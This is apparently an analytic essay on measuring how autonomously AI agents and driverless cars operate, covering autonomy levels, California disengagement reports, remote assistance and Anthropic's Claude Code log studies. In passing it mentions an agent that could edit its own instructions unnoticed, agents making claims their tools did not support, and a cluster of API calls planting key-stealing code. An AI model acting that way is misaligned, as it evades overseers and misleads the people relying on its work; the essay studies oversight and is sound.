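The human-in-the-loop score looks less reliable than its kappa suggests. Cihon and colleagues say that Dream Team and GraphRAG each have one sub-agent that needs a human and others that don't. By their own rule, both applications should get the middle score, but they scored Dream Team as never consulting the user and GraphRAG as always consulting the user. The code may explain these scores, but an evaluator evidently has to decide which sub-agent counts. Cihon and colleagues also wonder whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it for every mouse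 click.

Only the part of the method that measures impact has since been applied at a large scale. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, had a language model sort 177,436 public agent tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act. Human experts agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it and not on which tools it has, and a catalogue of tools doesn't include the configurations.

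### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, accept code inspection as a preliminary check that needs few resources, but object that it misses the interaction between agent and user. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and name five levels after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a user who asks an agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, keeping the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

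- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans the research, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises reports on request.
- **Level 2, collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the two divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent does most of the planning and work but asks the user for expertise and preferences, such as which literature to explore further. The user can request changes but may have no way to take over.
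- **Level 4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it needs something like a password, help with a failure or permission for a consequential action. It picks a format for the report and asks for confirmation, where a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other means of involvement.

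*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied these levels to 30 deployed products. It placed chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents mostly at levels 4 and 5. Tools for building business agents were at levels 1 and 2 while a person designed the agent, but the finished agents often ran at levels 3 to 5. One product could cover several levels; ChatGPT Agent, for example, covered levels 2 to 4. The researchers relied on public documentation and demos, not experimental testing, so these levels, like the AutoGen scores, mainly describe granted autonomy.

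### Adding help until the agent succeeds

Feng and colleagues also propose an experiment to find an agent's level, which they call an assisted evaluation. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold *T*, and a user is available to help.

1. The agent first attempts the tasks without any help. If it reaches *T*, it is at level 5.
2. If it falls short, the user gives the kind of help an approver would, such as accepting or rejecting proposed actions. In later rounds the user acts as a consultant, then a collaborator, then an operator, until the agent reaches *T*. The user records each involvement.
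3. The evaluator assigns a level from the record of the successful round.

Placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and adjusting from there.

They describe the aim in one place as the involvement that an agent *requests*, and in another as the minimum involvement *needed* to reach the threshold. These differ when an agent asks questions it could have done without.

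### An agent that keeps asking

Suppose a firm has an AutoGen agent that prepares expense reports. The agent can run any program on the firm's computer, outside a container and with no limit on rounds. The developer has set `human_input_mode` to "never" and kept the logs. The agent also has a tool for messaging the firm's accountant, and the code does not determine when the agent uses it. Code inspection gives this agent the highest score on every attribute except observability, where it gets a middle score.

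In use, the agent messages the accountant about eight times per report, mostly to ask which project a trip belongs to. An evaluator runs an assisted evaluation on 20 old reports, with *T* at 80%. When the accountant ignores all messages, the agent guesses and gets 9 reports (45%) right. When she only supplies passwords and approvals, it gets 11 (55%) right. When she also answers its questions about projects, it gets 17 (85%) right, which puts it at level 3.

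The two results are compatible. The developer granted the agent almost complete autonomy, and the agent exercised less because it kept consulting the accountant.

Suppose a better model can work out the projects from the staff calendar but still sends the same eight messages. When the accountant ignores them, the agent gets 17 reports right in the first round, so the procedure puts it at level 5, even though she has as many messages to answer in her normal work as before. An evaluator has to count the agent's messages while she is available to answer to measure how much involvement it requests, and withhold the answers to measure how much it needs. Both numbers seem worth reporting.

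### Models that ask and models that guess

The accountant's agent is invented, but real models do differ in how they use the same opportunity to ask questions. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same orchestration software and a tool for asking a simulated human questions. They introduced three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions, into each of 300 programming and database tasks. Many gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work.

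On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps by asking about them, and GPT-5.3-Codex resolved 14%. A code inspector would probably have given the two agents identical scores, because they differed only in the model. This is strong evidence for the objection that code doesn't show what a learned model will do.

GPT-5.3-Codex asked fewer questions than Claude Opus 4.6, but it was not more competent. With the missing information supplied in advance, GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of the database tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91%. When they had to ask for it, they solved 5% and 39%. Counting only questions could therefore make GPT-5.3-Codex look more autonomous, when it was mostly guessing wrong. The threshold in assisted evaluation guards against this mistake, because a round in which the agent fails doesn't count. Questions can also be useless. On the programming tasks, about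 three quarters of Claude Opus 4.6's questions were unrelated to any missing information.

Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection can't capture behaviour that emerges only in use, and they offer it as a complement to running the agent. Unlike a test run, inspection can rule out unattended action through the agent's software, whichever model the agent uses, if that software makes it wait for approval before every step. The evaluator still has to read carefully, because an AutoGen agent set to "always" may continue after a delay if the developer has configured an automatic reply.

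### The user as part of the test

For assisted evaluation, someone has to define the tasks and recognise a correct result, and the user has to cooperate. The Rathbun agent would have been difficult to evaluate this way because its operator had set no test of success and had told it not to ask questions.

Feng and colleagues present their procedure as a sketch and report no trial of it. An experiment in *Magentic-UI* (2025) comes fairly close to one. An agent completed 30.3% of 162 test tasks alone, 42.6% with a simulated user that ran on a stronger model, and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each task. With *T* at 50%, the agent would pass with the informed user but fail with the one that ran on a stronger model, so its level would depend partly on who was helping. The informed user also supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks. That could account for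 most of the improvement, and success with that kind of help is weak evidence of what the agent can do.

More help doesn't always improve the work, either. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on simulated workplace tasks, alone and with a simulated user. With the user, the agent completed more of the intended workflow, but it made more mistakes using tools and more claims that the tools' output didn't support. An evaluator who scored tool use could therefore keep adding help and move further from *T*.

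Simulated users also tend to be easier to work with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. A drop of that size would take the expense agent from 85% to 76%, below its threshold. Simulated users remain useful for quick, repeatable comparisons between agents, but an evaluator who wants to make claims about real users has to test with real users.

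### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that evaluators use such tests to issue *autonomy certificates*, stating the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given set of capabilities in a given environment. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, perhaps METR or a government institute, along with an *autonomy case*, meaning evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run private evaluations and either issue the certificate or ask for a revision. Other developers could then see how much user involvement to expect with the certified agent before connecting their own agents to it.

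Assisted evaluation alone would be weak evidence for such a certificate. It could show that the expense agent needed a consultant on 20 old reports, but the same agent might finish simpler reports without asking anyone, which is behaviour above level 3. To support a claim of "no higher", the outside body would probably also need to find a requirement for consultation in the code.

The certificate would also lapse easily, because Feng and colleagues would require renewal whenever the model, prompts, tools or environment changed, with a quicker review for minor updates. The Rathbun agent could have invalidated a certificate by editing its own instructions, without its operator noticing.

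## Driverless cars: counting human interventions on public roads

A driverless car has a clearer task than most software agents: to reach its destination lawfully and without hurting anyone. But it drives in an open environment, and its maker holds nearly all the records. For about a decade, the best-known public measure of how well these cars drove without human help was miles driven per *disengagement*, roughly an occasion when the self-driving software stops driving and a person takes over. The figures came from California, which dropped the measure in 2026.

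### Disengagement reports

California passed a law on autonomous vehicles in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote the first testing rules two years later. According to Autoblog (2014), a company had to register each car and driver, train the drivers and carry $5 million of insurance. It also had to report every year how often the safety drivers behind the wheel during tests had taken control because of a technology failure or another concern.

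*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, counted switching off the autonomous mode as a disengagement if a failure of the technology was detected or if safety required the driver to take over immediately. Switching it off to park at the end of a shift did not have to be reported. Companies reported the type of road, the cause and who initiated each disengagement, as well as the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

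Anyone could then divide the miles driven by the number of disengagements. Google, whose driverless car project later became the company Waymo, disclosed 341 disengagements in an early report. Consumer Watchdog, a Californian campaign group, carried an article noting that 272 of them were failures of the technology, a category that included broken wires. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* cites 124 failures in 635,868 miles for Waymo, or one every 5,128 miles, and compares this with figures for Delphi, a competitor. No other state required such reports, so California's figures became an informal ranking of the industry.

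Miles per disengagement measures exercised autonomy. It resembles Meakin's share of environment changes but counts miles instead of changes, and both measures rise whenever some of the help goes unrecorded.

### Why the ratio misleads

The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) states that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. One reason is that each company chooses where to test.

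Suppose two companies test the same car with the same software, and each drives 100,000 miles. The car needs a takeover every 10,000 miles on wide suburban roads and every 1,000 miles in a crowded city centre.

| | Suburban miles | City miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5,263 |
| Company B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 1 + 90 = 91 | 1,099 |

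Company A appears almost five times as good as company B, although their cars are identical. Even if company B made its car twice as reliable on both kinds of road, it would reach only about 2,200 miles per disengagement, still far below company A. A fair comparison would use separate rates for each kind of road, but outsiders couldn't calculate them because the reports gave the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven.

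Safety drivers also differ in caution. Over 100,000 miles, a car might make ten mistakes that would have ended badly and forty that it would have corrected itself. A driver who waits to see what happens might intervene only ten times, for a score of 10,000 miles per disengagement. One who takes over at the first sign of trouble would intervene fifty times and score 2,000. A company that cared about its ranking therefore had a reason to prefer the first driver, even though people would probably want the second one on their street.

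Companies also had some freedom in what they reported. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* notes that one company might report an event while another left out a nearly identical one. Engineers sometimes disengaged on purpose to check their systems, and some companies tested mostly in simulation or in other states. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, but the regulation itself covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. A company that followed the broader reading would have reported many more disengagements.

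An annual total also mixes different versions of the software. If a car disengages 100 times in its first 50,000 miles and, after a major update, ten times in the next 50,000, its annual score is 909 miles per disengagement. That score describes neither the old version, which averaged 500, nor the new one, which averages 5,000.

Finally, the reports covered only testing. Once a company ran a service under a deployment permit, it no longer had to report disengagements for that service, so the ranking left out the cars that had progressed furthest. Test cars in California covered just over 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, while Waymo alone now drives over 4 million miles a week across six US cities.

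### What California requires now

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the DMV's new rules were approved on 28 April 2026. The rules end disengagement reporting, which the DMV says did not provide "meaningful safety insights". The replacement reports become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect, which is late August 2026 if they took effect on the day of approval.

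The new rules rely on an SAE term, the *dynamic driving task*. This is the real-time work of driving, such as steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies that test cars to report several things:

- **System failures.** A company that tests with safety drivers reports every takeover in response to a malfunction that keeps the software from driving reliably.
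- **Immobilisations.** A company that tests without safety drivers reports the occasions when a car gets stuck, how long it stood there and how people got it moving again.
- **Hard braking.** Both kinds of company report when the software brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and sheds at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more.
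- **Miles.** Both report the miles that each car drove in autonomous mode.

Most of these reports are monthly. The rules as the DMV described them in February, when they were still a proposal, also extended the reports on failures, immobilisations and miles to deployed services.

The first item is closest to the old disengagement. It leaves out purely precautionary takeovers, so a cautious safety driver should worsen a company's figures less. A company also can't omit a takeover on the grounds that a simulation predicted the car would have coped. But the company still makes the first judgement about whether the software malfunctioned. If a driver takes over because the car is edging towards a cyclist, the company could call that a malfunction or a needless precaution.

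Sensors can measure hard braking, so counting it requires much less judgement. But hard braking is a proxy for trouble on the road and has little to do with human help. For example, a car can correctly brake hard for a child without anyone's involvement.

Readers will still be able to divide miles by failures and publish a new ranking. They will know the coordinates of each failure to four decimal places, but not how many miles each car drove on each kind of road. The example of the two companies would therefore still apply under the new rules.

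### Remote assistance

A car with nobody in the driver's seat can still get human help over a data connection. The DMV distinguishes a *remote driver*, who performs some or all of the dynamic driving task, from a *remote assistant*, who gives the car information, advice or a revised goal so it can continue its trip. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that remote drivers need a special permit, while assistants need only a valid driving licence.

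Remote assistance was the largest gap in the disengagement reports. The autonomous mode stays on while a remote assistant advises the car, so this help does not count as a disengagement, even if the car gets it at every junction.

The most detailed public figures come from Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors has since closed. In November 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote on the forum Hacker News that Cruise's cars were in remote assistance sessions 2% to 4% of the time. Cruise told CNBC that a session occurred every four to five miles on average, and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

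The help takes up little driving time but looks frequent when counted per mile. At an average speed of 10 miles per hour, a car takes 27 minutes to cover four and a half miles, and 2% to 4% of that time is about 30 to 65 seconds. A car with this much assistance could drive 50,000 miles without a disengagement and still have about 10,000 assistance sessions. Vogt added that the car resolved many of these itself before a person looked at them, so the number of sessions overstates how often someone helped.

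More recent figures are scarce. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their cars used remote assistance, and in what share of sessions the human input changed the car's driving plan. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey) reports that all seven refused to disclose the frequency. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the reply from the driverless truck company Aurora, says that the frequency "varies". May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objected that the numbers could mislead, because its rate kept changing as the technology improved and companies had no standard way of counting. That objection is reasonable, given what happened to miles per disengagement, but it is a better reason to agree on a common definition than to withhold the numbers.

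Waymo's reply to Markey gave the fullest account of what a company's staff do. It said that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 cars. About half work in the Philippines and the rest in the United States. They respond to requests from the cars, usually within seconds, rather than watching them continuously. Their tasks range from checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. In an earlier example from Waymo (2024), a car that encounters an odd arrangement of traffic cones might send a query about which lane the cones are meant to close.

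Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets a specially trained employee in the United States prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. According to Markey's office, Tesla's remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

Waymo does not publish the rate of requests. It says that the rate per mile has fallen considerably, that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers, and that the raw number is "not material" to understanding how well the system performs. The staffing figures are too imprecise to estimate the rate. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 working hours a week, during which the fleet drives over 4 million miles, or at least 340 miles per working hour. If each answer took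 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could answer one request for about every three miles the fleet drives. If they spent a tenth of their time on answers, it would be one every 28 miles, which is also consistent with what Waymo has disclosed.

The new California rules will require companies to disclose some remote assistance, but mainly when it fails. A company's report on an immobilised car must state whether a remote assistant tried to move it and whether an assistant's command eventually did. The company's safety case, the structured argument that its cars are acceptably safe, must also describe what triggers remote assistance and how fast assistants respond. The DMV's list of requirements for that description doesn't mention how often assistants help.

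### Advice and control

The companies argue that an answer from a human assistant doesn't make a car less autonomous. In its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo says that its software initiates the request, keeps performing the whole dynamic driving task while it waits, and can reject the answer. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a path and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to ride through. Waymo also says that the software may ask for context even when it could confidently proceed without it. Aurora compares its assistants to dispatchers, who advise human truck drivers but are not usually thought of as driving the trucks.

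Markey's office replies that a car which often needs guidance still relies heavily on people, whether or not they touch the steering. In a letter asking the federal road safety regulator to investigate, Markey (2026) called the cars "human-assisted driving systems". His office also doubts that the software reliably rejects bad advice. It cites a National Transportation Safety Board finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the software can fail to reject bad advice. A count of disengagements would also have missed this case, because the software was driving throughout.

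The two sides are partly talking about different functions. The car still does its own steering and braking, so the companies are right about the dynamic driving task. But when an assistant tells the car which lane is closed, a person has settled a question the car would otherwise have had to settle, which reduces the car's exercised autonomy over that decision. The reduction is small if the answer confirms what the car was about to do, and larger if the assistant draws a path that the car then follows. May Mobility's assistants can also approve manoeuvres outside the car's pre-approved behaviour, so the car's granted autonomy is limited too.

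How much a car needs an assistant's help depends on what would happen without it. Aurora says a truck that gets no response would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If so, the truck can stay safe without an assistant but may not reach its destination, and getting there is part of the goal. The companies' assurances are mostly about safety, not about how many trips the cars could complete alone. A company could measure this by withholding the assistants' answers on a sample of test-track trips and counting how many the cars finished, much as in an assisted evaluation of a software agent.

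Koopman, an engineer who writes about the safety of autonomous vehicles, thinks the dispute over autonomy is a distraction. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that the important question is whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. That seems like the right question for a regulator deciding whether to allow the service. But answering it doesn't help someone who wants to know how much the car does alone, for instance to predict what happens when the data connection fails across a whole city.

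### What a record without interventions can prove

Suppose every kind of intervention did appear in the record, and a car drove *n* miles without one. Its true rate of interventions could still be well above zero, because the car may have been lucky. If interventions occur independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the probability of a clean record is

*P*(no interventions) = e^(−*rn*).

The highest rate still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving e^(−*rn*) = 0.05 gives *rn* = −ln 0.05, or about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

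California requires 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver before a company may test an ordinary car without one. If a car covers this distance without an intervention, the 95% upper bound on its intervention rate is 3 per 50,000 miles, or one every 16,700 miles, so it may still need help that often. A single intervention raises the bound to about 4.7 per 50,000 miles, or one every 10,500 miles.

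The calculation assumes that interventions are independent, but they often come in clusters, since one badly marked diversion can confuse every car that passes. A clean record is then weaker evidence than its mileage suggests. The DMV evidently expects clusters, because it asks companies to state in their immobilisation reports whether several of their cars got stuck within 50 metres of each other. The bound also applies only to the mix of roads in the record, so 50,000 clean suburban miles are weak evidence about driving in the city centre.

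The rarer an event is, the more miles it takes to bound its rate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this to deaths. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are at least as safe, a company would need 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. They concluded that test driving alone couldn't show whether the cars were safe enough before they went on sale.

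Large commercial fleets have made this distance much easier to reach. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, so they cover 275 million miles in about 69 weeks. In its reply to Markey, the company reported results for its first 127 million fully autonomous miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would give an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles, more than twice the human rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo instead claims 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas. This is the company's own figure, but such crashes are common enough to compare over 127 million miles.

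However, the rule of three assumes a constant rate, and a company may change its software many times in 69 weeks. A car might drive 300,000 miles without an intervention, 50,000 on each of six software versions. If all six versions are equally reliable, the upper bound is one intervention every 100,000 miles. If the latest version may behave quite differently from the others, only its own 50,000 miles count, and the bound is again one every 16,700. The appropriate bound is probably between these two, because engineers usually change part of the software and keep the rest.

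Engineers can narrow the gap by running each new version through simulations of situations that earlier versions met on the road. Waymo, for example, says it checks in every release cycle whether the car still refuses unsafe path suggestions. Such tests are good at catching known mistakes that return, but weaker at catching new mistakes in situations that nobody thought to simulate. To find those, the company has to start accumulating road miles again.

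The company knows which software version drove which miles, but outsiders generally don't. In monthly reports on system failures, California asks companies for the time, place and cause of each failure, but not the software version. The DMV can request the version when it investigates an incident. If failures become less frequent in the monthly reports, readers can't tell whether the software improved or the company moved its cars to easier streets.

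## Coding agents in daily use: Anthropic's study of its own logs

Makers of coding agents hold records much like those of the robotaxi companies. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions to estimate how much people let Claude, the company's family of AI models, do alone. Anthropic had records of what users asked for and what the agents did, but it didn't choose the tasks, and the agents worked on other people's files and systems.

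Anthropic was studying its own product, and Claude did much of the classifying. The company concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, and it would benefit commercially if customers believed this. Outsiders can't check the logs, and privacy constraints kept Anthropic's own researchers from inspecting the underlying conversations by hand. The researchers validated Claude's classifications against internal data where they could. Anthropic lists many of the study's weaknesses, often in footnotes.

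### Whole sessions and single actions

Half of the study concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Because Anthropic runs the product, it could follow each session from start to finish and see how long the agent worked, when the agent asked a question and when the user interrupted. These results cover only Claude Code, which people use overwhelmingly for software engineering.

The other half concerns Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software sends requests to Claude. The researchers drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, such as running a command or sending an email. The sample covers agents from thousands of customers, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests into one session. For each call, it had the instructions and the conversation up to that point, but no record of what the customer's software did next.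 If an agent drafted a refund and a clerk approved it in another program, the call would look the same as one from an agent that issued refunds without approval.

Anthropic uses "autonomy" informally and treats it as a feature of a deployment, so it depends on the model, the user and the product together. The study therefore mostly measures exercised autonomy, but one of its measures, the use of automatic approval, is a measure of granted autonomy.

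### How long the agent runs

For Claude Code, the main proxy for autonomy was the length of a turn. A turn starts when the agent begins work on a message and ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. An approval does not end a turn, so a long turn may contain many approvals.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Anthropic paid more attention to the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. It rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

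Two later datasets allow a rough comparison. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from developers who had chosen to publish their agents' logs with their code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from corporate clients of Jellyfish, a firm that analyses software teams' data.

| Source | Whose Claude Code turns | Median | 99.9th percentile |
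|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All interactive users | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers with public logs | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Employees of client companies | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

The medians are closer than they look, because Jellyfish counts in whole minutes and its formula can't give less than one minute. In all three sources, the typical turn is very short and a few last around an hour. This is decent outside support for Anthropic's numbers.

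The meaning of a long turn is less clear. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found one agent that had spent over three hours waiting for an automated build and test process to finish. Another ran a check every ten minutes and produced no output. Both agents were working without human direction, but they made few decisions.

Turn length also depends on how fast the agent works. Anthropic offers a fast mode for one of its models that generates output 2.5 times as quickly. If an agent spent a whole 45-minute turn generating text, the same work in fast mode would take 18 minutes, and its autonomy would appear lower by this proxy. An agent that split the work among several helper agents running at once would also finish sooner.

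The percentile can move when the mix of users changes, even if nobody behaves differently. If one in a thousand of a group's turns lasts more than 45 minutes, and an equal number of beginners joins and takes as many turns, all of them short, then only one turn in two thousand lasts more than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile falls to the duration that the original users exceed once in 500 turns. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic gives this as one likely reason for the decline. Another likely reason it gives is that people returned from the holidays and moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

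### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

When Anthropic collected its data, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve each command and file edit. Users could instead let the agent act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

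Users give the agent more freedom and also interrupt it more often, which Anthropic attributes to a change in how they supervise it. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the agent proposes it, and so rarely needs to interrupt. With approvals off, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent partway through a turn.

A little algebra shows what this explanation requires. Let *a* be the interruption rate per turn with auto-approval and *m* the rate with manual approval, and assume that sessions of both kinds have equally many turns and that neither rate changes with experience. Then

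0.2*a* + 0.8*m* = 5% for new users, and

0.4*a* + 0.6*m* = 9% for experienced users.

The solution is *a* = 21% and *m* = 1%. The switch to auto-approval could therefore account for the whole rise only if users interrupt about twenty times as often with auto-approval on as with it off. That gap is large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within each mode, perhaps because, as Anthropic suggests, they take on harder tasks or have learned to spot trouble early. Separate interruption rates for the two modes would show whether the switch explains the whole rise.

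The interruption rate alone is also a misleading measure of human involvement because it leaves out approvals. A user who approves ten actions in each of ten turns has stepped in 100 times, but the interruption rate is 0%. If the user instead turns approvals off and interrupts once in those ten turns, the rate rises to 10%, even though the user stepped in only once and the agent exercised far more autonomy. For driverless cars, more interventions per mile usually did mean less autonomy, but safety drivers don't approve each of the car's actions.

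The comparison of new and experienced users partly compares different people. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been unusually willing to trust the agent from the beginning. The default setting also affects the comparison, because some beginners would have preferred auto-approval but hadn't yet found the option.

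### What an approval proves

A user's approval of an action is weak evidence that they checked it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts and warns that manual review can become habitual. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem "approval fatigue".

You can't tell from the acceptance rate alone whether a user is supervising well. If three of 100 proposed commands are harmful, a careful user who rejects those three and a careless user who rejects three harmless ones instead both approve 97%. In *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, Li and Nakahara (2026) propose splitting the acceptance rate by whether the proposal was correct, which would separate the two users. When they tested this on a simulated analyst choosing charts, the measure recovered the tendency to accept that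 they had programmed in. They haven't tried it on people, and with coding agents someone would first have to decide which commands were harmful.

Auto-approval has also become harder to interpret since then. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced a mode that *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes as letting Claude make permission decisions while safeguards monitor actions before they run. In August Anthropic made this mode the default on several subscription plans. Repeating the February measurement now would probably show a jump in sessions without manual approval, even if users trusted the agent no more than before.

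Anthropic concluded from its findings that rules requiring a human to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The 97% figure supports this fairly well. The rise in interruptions is weaker support because it shows only that experienced users are watching at least some of the time, not that they catch the actions that matter.

### Questions, interruptions and corrections

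The agent can also stop to ask the user a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of cases it was offering a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed credentials or access. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

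Baumann and colleagues found the opposite: in their Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification. The agent asked in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. They were surprised at how far their figure for the agent's questions fell below Anthropic's. The two studies cover different groups of users and may also count questions differently. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a dedicated question tool, which would miss questions the agent typed at the end of an ordinary reply. The claim that the agent stops more often than its users stop it is uncertain until someone applies the same counting rule to both sets of logs.

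In Baumann and colleagues' data, the interruption rate also misses most user objections. After about 46% of prompts, the user's next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Counting interruptions as well, users objected about half the time, and only around a tenth of those objections were interruptions. The agent still acted alone until each turn ended, so a later correction doesn't cancel its autonomy during that turn. But a user may have steered every step of a session without interrupting it. A language model did the labelling, and Baumann and colleagues advise against taking such labels at face value.

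Users sometimes interrupt the agent for reasons other than correcting it. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, hanging or excessive, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone.

Public logs have their own biases. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from the company that makes the logging tool, and sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely are missing from the dataset. Researchers outside the AI companies also tend to reuse the same logs. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), 5,785 of the 20,574 sessions come from SWE-chat, so the two studies aren't fully independent checks on Anthropic's study.

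### Who makes the decisions

Running time and interruptions are weak evidence of who decided what. A later Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), measures this more directly in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

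This measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of autonomy than elapsed time is. The results also support Bradshaw and colleagues' objection to assigning a single level of autonomy to a whole system, because the same agent was fairly independent in one function and much less so in the other. Merging the two shares would bring back the counting problem from the robot formulas. If a user made 7 of 10 planning decisions and 8 of 40 execution decisions in a session, the user's overall share would be 15 out of 50, or 30%. If a classifier grouped the same execution decisions into 10 larger ones, 2 of them the user's, the overall share would be 9 out of 20, or 45%. The separate planning and execution shares would stay at 70% and 20%.

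Anthropic also counted how many actions followed each prompt. The average was about ten, with about five in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice at the task and twelve where the user seemed to be an expert. This difference does not by itself show that experts granted more autonomy, because Claude rated expertise partly by how precisely users framed their directions, and one precise message can contain more direction than five vague ones. Similarly, a robot whose supervisor sends a complete plan for the shift in one message can take many actions per message without having more autonomy.

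The study excludes non-interactive use, in which software starts the agent and no user takes part in the conversation. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity. It is also likely to be the most autonomous, so the averages probably understate how much Claude Code does alone.

### Rating single actions from 1 to 10

For the API sample, Claude read each tool call in context and scored its risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and a 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. A higher autonomy score meant that the agent appeared to be operating more independently rather than following explicit instructions. The researchers then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores.

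| Cluster of actions | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
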